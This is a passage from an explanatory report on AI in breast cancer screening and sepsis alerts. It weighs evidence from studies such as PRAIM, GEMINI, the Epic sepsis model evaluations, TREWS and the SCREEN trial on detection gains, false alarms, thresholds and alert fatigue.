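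AI alone appeared to be the best value in the British model, saving £160 per woman. Its effect on health was uncertain, ranging from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. At £20,000 per QALY, even that loss is worth only about £15, so the staff savings determine the result. The model also assumes that cancers found by AI have the same mix of stages and the same rate of overdiagnosis as those found by radiologists. If AI finds more cancers that would never have caused harm, treatment costs and harm to women would both be greater than the model predicts.

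## Breast screening: showing the AI's opinion only after the radiologist has read

In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI score before they examined the images. A screening programme can instead withhold the AI's opinion until the radiologist has reached a decision, and show it only if it differs from that decision. The radiologist's first judgement is then independent of the AI, and the AI may still catch what the radiologist missed.

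A reader study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, illustrates the risk of showing radiologists the AI's opinion while they read. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without AI support. With the AI, specificity rose from 67% to 85%, but the radiologists flagged 295 of the 379 cancers, compared with 318 without it. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, so the size of the effect may differ there.

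### An alert and a tag

Germany's PRAIM study tested delayed alerts in routine screening. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus conference follows if either finds it suspicious. Each radiologist could use their usual viewing software or a viewer with two AI features from Vara, a Berlin company.

The first, called the "safety net", uses an AI model tuned for high specificity to pick out the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. The radiologist reads the images without seeing this result. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls one of these mammograms normal. The alert outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist must either reject it or accept it and change the assessment.

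The second feature is a "normal" tag. A separate model, tuned for high sensitivity, gives it to the roughly 60% of mammograms it rates least suspicious. The tag is visible in the worklist before the radiologist opens the images, and the viewer can line up all the tagged examinations for quick reading. The reading is therefore not fully independent of the AI, because the radiologist already knows whether the mammogram was tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* acknowledges that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false recalls.

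### What the alerts found

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

| Stage | Women | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 | |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 100% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 9% |

Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, and the consensus conferences then decided against recall in half of those cases. Radiologists evaluated about 11 alerts for each cancer found. One in 2.7 recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 6.9 recalls in the whole AI group.

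The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women. The PRAIM paper describes all of them as cancers that would otherwise have been missed. This is certain only if the other radiologist had also called the mammogram normal, because one suspicious reading sends a case to the conference. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were in situ, compared with 20% of all cancers in the AI group, so overdiagnosis is a concern, as it was in MASAI.

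Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had a cancer that an examination would have found, and others may have been spared a needless recall. The researchers plan to look for cancers diagnosed over the following two to three years.

In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of the same software on stored Norwegian mammograms, knowing which had been followed by an interval cancer. If the most suspicious 1% had all gone to consensus, radiologists would have discussed 9.2% of examinations instead of 8.8%, or roughly 4,000 more. These extra examinations included 96 interval cancers, about one in 40, that neither radiologist had selected for discussion. This count leaves out cancers found at the next screening, but it suggests that most alerts radiologists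 reject are false and that a small share are missed chances to find a cancer earlier.

### What happened to mammograms tagged normal

The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to consensus and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer per 95 recalls, and one per 7,745 tagged examinations. Tagged examinations accounted for 16% of all recalls in the AI group but 1.2% of the cancers.

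Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination, 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on a safety-net examination. If each alert shown took about 70 extra seconds, the alerts added about 43 hours of reading over the whole study, or about 13 minutes per cancer found, not counting any time spent in conference. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so it cannot show that the tag saved time. Radiologists may read unremarkable mammograms quickly anyway.

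The researchers also simulated a programme in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. Readings fell by 56.7%. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower. Like the simulations in the previous section, this one reuses the radiologists' old decisions, so it may understate recalls, which rose in AITIC.

The simulation also gives little information about cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. When Hovda and colleagues treated the lowest-scoring 70% of Norwegian examinations as normal, this group contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening and 34.5% of the interval cancers. Together these come to about one cancer per 1,000 examinations. Radiologists had missed the interval cancers too, so leaving those mammograms unread would have done little harm compared with current practice. But of the 107 screen-detected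 cancers in the group, 12 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Such errors are very rare, but a programme would find them hard to explain to the women concerned.

According to Vara's *PRAIM*, 40% of Germany's screening centres use the company's software. Stefan Bunk, a co-founder of Vara and co-author of the study, suggested in Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* that the AI could replace one of the two initial readers. A more cautious option is to add AI to double reading, which the G-BA (2025), the committee that decides what Germany's public health insurance covers, has mentioned as a development of growing importance.

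### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7. The main reason for caution is that women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, often after seeing whether it had a normal tag. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Their reasons were practical. For example, marks made in one program did not display well in the other at consensus conferences. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the AI group probably had fewer cancers to find.

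The researchers learned of this habit during the study and replaced their planned analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its readers would use the AI viewer, given who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged the images as normal. They then weighted each examination by the estimated probability that it would have been in the other group, which gave the most influence to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to be in either group. For example, suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 90 of every 100 tagged examinations. Each of the 90 counts as 0.1 in the AI group and each of the other 10 counts as 0.9 in the control group, so this pair adds a total weight of 9 to each group.

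The results depend heavily on this adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0, a difference of only 8%, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. After adjustment, the recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 against 38.3. Since the AI group had more of the unremarkable mammograms, its higher unadjusted recall rate probably reflects which radiologists used the AI most.

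Adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers included, and radiologists may have chosen a viewer for other reasons, such as how difficult an untagged mammogram looked. To test for remaining bias, the team repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference in detection was 0.8%, close to the zero expected without bias, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible. It is reassuring that MASAI, which did assign women at random, also found about one extra cancer per 1,000.

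The extra cancers were mostly in situ. After adjustment, detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women for in situ cancers and from 4.8 to 5.2 for invasive cancers, though the invasive increase could be due to chance.

### A second look by senior readers

In PRAIM, the radiologist who had called a mammogram normal also judged the AI's alert. In GEMINI, a British study, the routine readers never saw the AI's result. A panel of two or three senior readers judged the cases that only the AI had flagged for recall, with the regions it had marked as suspicious outlined on the images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives the results for 10,889 women in Grampian, Scotland.

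The AI alone flagged 1,345 women, or 12%. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. The extra review therefore increased cancer detection by 10.4% and recalls by 11.3%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and none of the four in situ cancers was low-grade. In four of the 11 cases, one of the two routine readers had wanted to recall the woman, but a third reader had decided against it.

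A team member timed the reviews with a stopwatch. The panel took no more than 30 seconds over 63% of the cases and no more than a minute over 90%. It recalled 0.8% of the women whose cases it decided within 30 seconds, but five of the 16 whose cases took more than two minutes. If each review took the maximum time in its band, the timed reviews took about 18 hours, or 100 minutes per additional cancer, with two or three people at each review. The reviews came on top of the ordinary readings and, by the study's count, added 6% to the number of readings. The researchers argue that the design does not increase overall reading time, because most reviews were no slower than an ordinary reading, but this does not account for the added readings.

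A higher threshold would have made the panel's work more efficient. At the next setting, the AI would have flagged 896 women instead of 1,345, and the extra review would have led to 45 recalls and found 10 of the 11 cancers. The researchers also simulated having the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. Combined with the extra review, this would cut readings by 31% if one person did each review, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. Since GEMINI's panels had two or three members, 25% and 19% are more realistic. The AI could not assess about one examination in ten, so gains across a whole programme would be smaller.

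### How often panels overrule a correct flag

GEMINI's senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's flags, and the consensus panels in ScreenTrustCAD dismissed a similar share. In that trial, either radiologist or the AI could send a woman to consensus discussion, where the two radiologists on the panel could see the AI's score and marks. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) gives counts that imply the AI alone flagged 1,898 women. The panels recalled 87 of them, and 19 had cancer.

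| | PRAIM | GEMINI | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had called the mammogram normal | At least one radiologist | The routine readers | Both radiologists |
| AI flags reviewed, per 1,000 women | 9 | 124 | 34 |
| Flagged women recalled | 24% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| Flags reviewed per cancer | 11 | 122 | 100 |
| Cancers found after a flag, per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

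PRAIM needed far fewer reviews per cancer, mainly because its alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. Some alerts may also have been for women the other radiologist had already flagged.

In ScreenTrustCAD, panels recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged, and 15% of those recalled had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panels were more likely to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. The cancer rate was higher among women recalled on the AI's flag alone, which fits this explanation because it suggests that panels wanted stronger evidence before acting on the AI. With only 19 cancers, though, the difference could be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a related concern that radiologists agreed with the software too often when it was wrong and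 too rarely when it was right.

Researchers can count the correct flags that panels overrule only if they know which dismissed women later developed cancer. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check this for 45,602 women from two London centres because they had records covering the 39 months after screening. They replaced the second reader's original verdict with the verdict of Google's AI, the system Kelly and colleagues evaluated. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then decided the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration either with or without the AI as second reader.

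Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about 33% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings or at the next screening, compared with 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8% and 6%, so most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared.

The pairs overruled 93 correct AI flags, 80 of them for these later cancers. The AI had flagged roughly 105 of the later cancers, so the pairs overruled about three-quarters of those flags. They overruled nearly the same share of its flags on women without cancer (74%, or 2,307 of 3,124), so arbitration did almost nothing to separate the AI's correct flags from its false ones when cancers were not yet obvious.

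However, not all of the 93 decisions were misjudgements. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong place. A reader who saw healthy tissue in the marked area had good grounds to dismiss the flag. Accepting every flag would also have meant recalling another 2,307 women without cancer to find at most 93 more cancers, or about 25 women without cancer for each one found. By comparison, about one in five of the women recalled after arbitration had cancer.

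### What the false flags look like

Knowing what typically leads AI to flag mammograms from women without cancer could help radiologists judge its flags. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed Norwegian mammograms that two different AI models had both placed among the most suspicious 5%. They compared 120 mammograms from women who remained free of cancer for six years with 120 from women in whom radiologists had found cancer at that screening.

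In the women without cancer, about 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications alone, small calcium deposits that are common in healthy breasts. Calcifications were the only sign in 25% of the cancers. The most common sign of cancer was a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, which appeared in 29% of the cancers and in none of the women without cancer. Both Norwegian models had given these women high scores, so using one model to check the other would not have removed the false flags. In the London study, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey also complained that the AI flagged too many calcifications.

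The two reviewing radiologists rated 93% of the cancer-free mammograms as normal when they could compare them with an earlier examination, but only 58% when they could not. They rated nearly all the rest of this second group as probably benign. In Norway, that rating would send the case to a consensus meeting. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, so they were probably quicker to dismiss the marks than they would be in practice.

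Neither AI model compared a mammogram with earlier ones, nor did the systems in GEMINI and the London study. In GEMINI, the lack of notable change since the last mammogram was the reason for 54% of dismissals. An AI that made this comparison might raise far fewer false alarms, but an unchanged mammogram does not rule out cancer. Warren and colleagues found 93 correct flags that readers had overruled. Earlier images were available in 75% of these cases, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Some readers may have mistaken a slow-growing cancer for a harmless feature because it had looked much the same three years before.

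## Sepsis alerts: where hospitals set the threshold and what the alarms cost

A sepsis model scores every patient in the hospital repeatedly, whereas a mammography AI scores each examination once. In most mammography programmes a radiologist looks at the images whatever the score, but hospital staff never look at most sepsis scores. They notice the model only when a score reaches the threshold, so the threshold largely determines how much work the model creates and how many patients it misses.

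Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its early signs, such as fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, have many other causes, so doctors and nurses can easily overlook it on a busy ward. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospitalisations a year in the United States, and cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 5,072 patients with severe sepsis in which mortality was significantly higher when antibiotics came more than about two hours late. Figures like these are why hospitals want a warning even an hour or two earlier, although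 patients who wait longer for treatment may differ in other ways too.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals come from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the record. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using the latest vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and other entries. The score ranks patients and is not a probability. Each hospital chooses its own threshold and decides what happens when a patient's score reaches it.

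Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test on its own patients, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* summarises. When the team compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score in only 63% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.63), where chance would give 50%. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The alerts could have speeded up treatment for only 7% of the patients with sepsis, because the rest either had no alert or received antibiotics in good time anyway.

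Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics, the score rose and could trigger an alert for an infection the doctor already suspected. Dutta and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began. The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of nine hospitals described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

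### Four hospitals, four thresholds

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally.

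To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at each site that would flag 60% of patients with sepsis before its onset. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
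| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but no single threshold would have suited all four. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating the model. At that threshold, Michigan would still have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three sites would have caught more than 60% but with extra false alerts.

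MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was much rarer among its patients, so only one alert in five was correct, compared with one in four at Oregon.

Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than infections they develop in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, while at Michigan and Oregon most began later. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal vital signs, so patients about to develop sepsis are harder to pick out.

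The 60% sensitivity overstates how many patients get a warning. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are included, the model would have given a usable warning for about 42% of sepsis patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The missing warnings may matter less than these figures suggest, because patients meet the definition only if staff take a culture and start antibiotics, which usually means someone already suspected an infection.

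### Why the figures per patient look better than the figures per alert

The PPVs in the table count each patient once. A patient counts as a true positive if any score reaches the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. A nurse on the ward, however, sees a single alert about a patient who may develop sepsis in the next few hours.

Suppose a patient's score reaches the threshold 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and stays there. Counted per patient, this is one correct prediction. But the model has produced 96 scores in that time, and only the last 16 fall within four hours of onset. If each score is counted as a prediction that sepsis will begin within four hours, the other 80 are false alarms. A patient who stays in hospital for a week with a high score and never develops sepsis adds one false positive to the per-patient count and several hundred to the per-score count.

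Wong and colleagues calculated how many high scores staff would have to evaluate for each correct one. If a score counted as correct when sepsis developed at any later point in the stay, the number was 4 to 8, depending on the site. It was 21 to 35 if sepsis had to begin within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 if it had to begin within four. A hospital that uses the model to keep a watch list of patients for the whole stay can therefore expect far fewer wasted checks than one that sends a doctor to the bedside at every alert.

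As a rough estimate, if each check took ten minutes and nurses checked each flagged patient once, Michigan's nurses would spend about 75 minutes for each case of sepsis that the model detected. If they checked at every high score, they would spend more than 11 hours for each high score that was followed by sepsis within four hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model per patient and per prediction on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, with a threshold of 25. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

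They argue that the usual per-patient method is biased as well as different. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window clinicians can't identify at the time, and discards any earlier false alarms. For all other patients, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. This is less strict than it sounds because the median stay was under five hours for patients without sepsis and almost seven days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to produce a false alarm.

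The AUROC of 0.62 is probably too pessimistic for many hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's general version, without local retraining. They also started two hours after admission and calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay, which removed the easy comparison between newly arrived patients, who often have sepsis, and patients on their fifth day, who rarely do. Wong and colleagues reported per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours for retrained models. In both studies, however, the great majority of individual alerts were false.

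A single threshold also performs very differently across age groups. In the Boston hospitals, a threshold of 25 caught only 35% of patients under 34 who had sepsis and flagged fewer than 1% of those without it. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of those with sepsis and flagged about a third of those without it. A geriatric ward would therefore receive far more false alarms than staff would expect from the hospital's average.

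### Silencing repeated alerts

Hospitals usually silence further alerts about a patient for a fixed time, so that staff don't have to respond to the same high score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but a high proportion were still false.

Muting alerts can also hide a correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and each one blocks later alerts. For example, a patient might trigger an alert at 8 a.m., and a doctor might examine her and reasonably decide that she does not have sepsis. If her blood pressure falls at noon, the system cannot alert staff again until 4 p.m. Staff may also take the lack of an alert as reassurance, which is the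 error of omission described earlier. A hospital could allow a new alert during the muted period if the score rises sharply, though neither study tested such a rule.

### What counts as sepsis

Researchers have to decide from the records which patients had sepsis, and their definition changes how well a model appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions by testing a sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits and stays. Mass General Brigham had trained the model on its own data but had not yet shown the scores to clinicians.

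Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, as shown by orders for cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, relies on older criteria that combine general signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), designed for public health statistics, requires a longer course of antibiotics. The positive predictive values (PPVs) below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

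| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3, which classifies more than twice as many patients as having sepsis. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, a score of 9, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all patients, most of whom went home from the emergency department or did not develop sepsis.

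The dispute over the first Epic model also arose from disagreement about definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. Dutta and colleagues cite another study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first model, compared with 0.63 in the Michigan study.

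Under any definition of sepsis that depends on cultures and antibiotics, clinicians' own decisions help determine who counts as a case. A patient who has sepsis but is never treated is not recorded as a case. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both cultures and antibiotics for a patient who turns out to have another illness, the records may show a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts could have inflated their results in this way, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not change when the sites switched models. The silent tests are reassuring because, at a sensitivity of about 60%, their PPVs (20% at Mass General Brigham and 14.5% in the Boston study) were within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts.

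The second version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the first. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can reveal poor circulation). The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and among the patients it caught, the model was a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3. Excluding those recorded after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75, so some of the model's predictive performance there may still come from doctors' decisions to order a test.

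### Who gets the alert, and whether they must answer

Two hospitals with the same model and threshold can still set up their alerts differently, for example in who receives them. A nurse is usually closest to the patient, but a doctor has to prescribe the treatment. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes two children's emergency departments where the alert goes to a nurse and prompts the team to gather for a short discussion of the patient, called a sepsis huddle. Wong and colleagues recommend huddles or a nurse's bedside check to sort true alerts from false ones before anyone starts treatment.

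Hospitals also choose whether an alert interrupts the doctor's work. A pop-up window is hard to miss, but the doctor may have opened the record for another reason. A passive alert, such as an icon beside the patient's name, is less distracting but easier to overlook. Hospitals must also decide whether to require a response. This leaves a record that managers can check, though a click does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

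The choice of threshold matters because staff stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong, a problem known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, cites one large health system where staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to both workload and the model's inaccuracy.

### TREWS: a passive alert that doctors answered

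Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with these problems in mind. It marks a patient with an icon in the electronic record instead of interrupting the doctor. A doctor who opens the alert can see which findings triggered it and which treatments the patient has received, and then records whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse can check the patient first and pass the alert on.

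*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experiences with TREWS, reports that the developers changed the system after hearing from its users. At the hospital studied, TREWS sends an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears. This shortens the advance warning, but clinicians are more likely to see a reason for the alert when they reach the patient. The system also accounts for chronic illnesses that can look like sepsis in the data.

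Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and stays and issued 31,591 alerts, or about 7 per 100. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

The doctors had seen the alert before they judged the patient, so the 38% is not quite a PPV. When the researchers later applied their own criteria to the records, about 25% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That still compares well with the Epic model's 13% to 26%, because TREWS caught 82% of cases and the Epic model caught 60%. The comparison is only approximate, since the two systems were tested on different patients using different definitions.

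Even with good engagement, clinicians wrongly dismissed nearly three in ten of the alerts they assessed for patients who met the criteria for sepsis. They were more likely to dismiss such an alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient lacked the typical symptoms. A warning could be most useful for patients without those symptoms, since a doctor is less likely to think of sepsis unaided. Clinicians also responded more slowly in units that had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue setting in even with a fairly accurate system.

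### Why prompt confirmation does not prove that the alert saved lives

The best-known result about TREWS comes from patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Their mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. All the patients compared had alerts, but staff responded to them differently. Nobody assigned patients to have an alert or to go without one, although the October 2026 commentary calls the study a trial.

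Those responses may have depended on things that also affect survival. In Freethink's example, a short-staffed or overwhelmed team may leave an alert unanswered for hours and may also be slow with fluids, tests and other care. Obvious sepsis is easier to confirm, and may be easier to treat correctly, than sepsis in a patient with a confusing mixture of illnesses. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could adjust only for what the records contained. Quick confirmation was followed by earlier antibiotics, so TREWS plausibly helps, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

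Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces alerts can also mislead because, as Arabi and colleagues point out, alerts lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients, of whom 20 die. With alerts, it diagnoses another 25 patients with mild illness, of whom one dies. Mortality among patients with diagnosed sepsis falls from 20% to about 17%, although nobody has lived longer. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital adopted the first Epic model, which performed poorly elsewhere. The diagnosis of milder cases may help explain that result. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality with alerts, but this average is only as reliable as the comparisons in those studies.

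### SCREEN: a randomised test of a very simple alert

The SCREEN trial avoided this problem by counting deaths among all the patients on a ward, whether or not they had sepsis. It ran from October 2019 to July 2021 in five Saudi hospitals and analysed 60,055 patients. The alert used a rule called qSOFA, not machine learning. The rule gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more per minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert.

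Arabi and colleagues describe an alert that was hard to ignore. The patient's nurse saw a pop-up with instructions to notify the doctors and record having done so. The nurse in charge of the ward received an audible notification on a mobile device. A doctor who opened the patient's record saw another pop-up, with a question about whether the patient had sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and "no" for 12, while "remind me later" brought it back the next time a doctor opened the record. Managers could see how quickly each ward responded, and they received reports every two weeks.

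At first the system calculated alerts on all 45 wards without showing them to anyone. About every two months, five more randomly chosen wards began to receive them. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the alerts, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. Patients whose alerts were shown come mostly from the later months, so the result can be distorted by anything else that changed over time, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which began a few months into this trial.

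Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) in the group with alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) in the group without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and between periods, mortality was 15% lower with alerts (ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

The whole benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Adjusting is reasonable because the patients with alerts were sicker. Of these patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 15.8%. If a sicker group has the same death rate, something may well have helped it. But the estimate depends on how well a statistical model can separate the effect of the alerts from that of a pandemic. The trial is better evidence than any before-and-after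 study, though less convincing than a trial in which the unadjusted death rates differed.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial, reports that alerts went off for 14.6% of patients on wards where staff could see the alerts, and that doctors judged about a third of these patients to have sepsis. If the adjusted estimate is right, hospitals would need to screen 206 patients to prevent one death. At the trial's alert rate, about 30 of those 206 patients would have an alert, and preventing a death would easily justify a nurse's phone call and a doctor's visit for each of them.

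The alerts also led to more treatment. Among patients whose alerts were visible, 14.4% received an order for intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those whose alerts were hidden. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, after adjustment, patients with visible alerts were 2.17 times as likely to get fluids and 1.30 times as likely to have a lactate test. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% of them started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% of patients with hidden alerts.

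The alerts may also have done some harm. After adjustment, patients in the group with alerts had 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, and 20% higher odds of needing new dialysis or similar kidney support. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also rose. But fewer patients acquired drug-resistant bacteria, and fewer needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure. The estimates for these outcomes rely on the same kind of adjustment as the estimate for deaths, so a hospital that accepts the benefit as real should take the harms just as seriously.

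Mortality fell in patients with and without a documented infection, which suggests that the alert worked partly as a general alarm for patients who were getting worse. In the trial, each group of wards also received training when its alerts began, and managers then monitored how staff responded, so a hospital that copied only the alert rule might not get the same result.

### What a complex model adds

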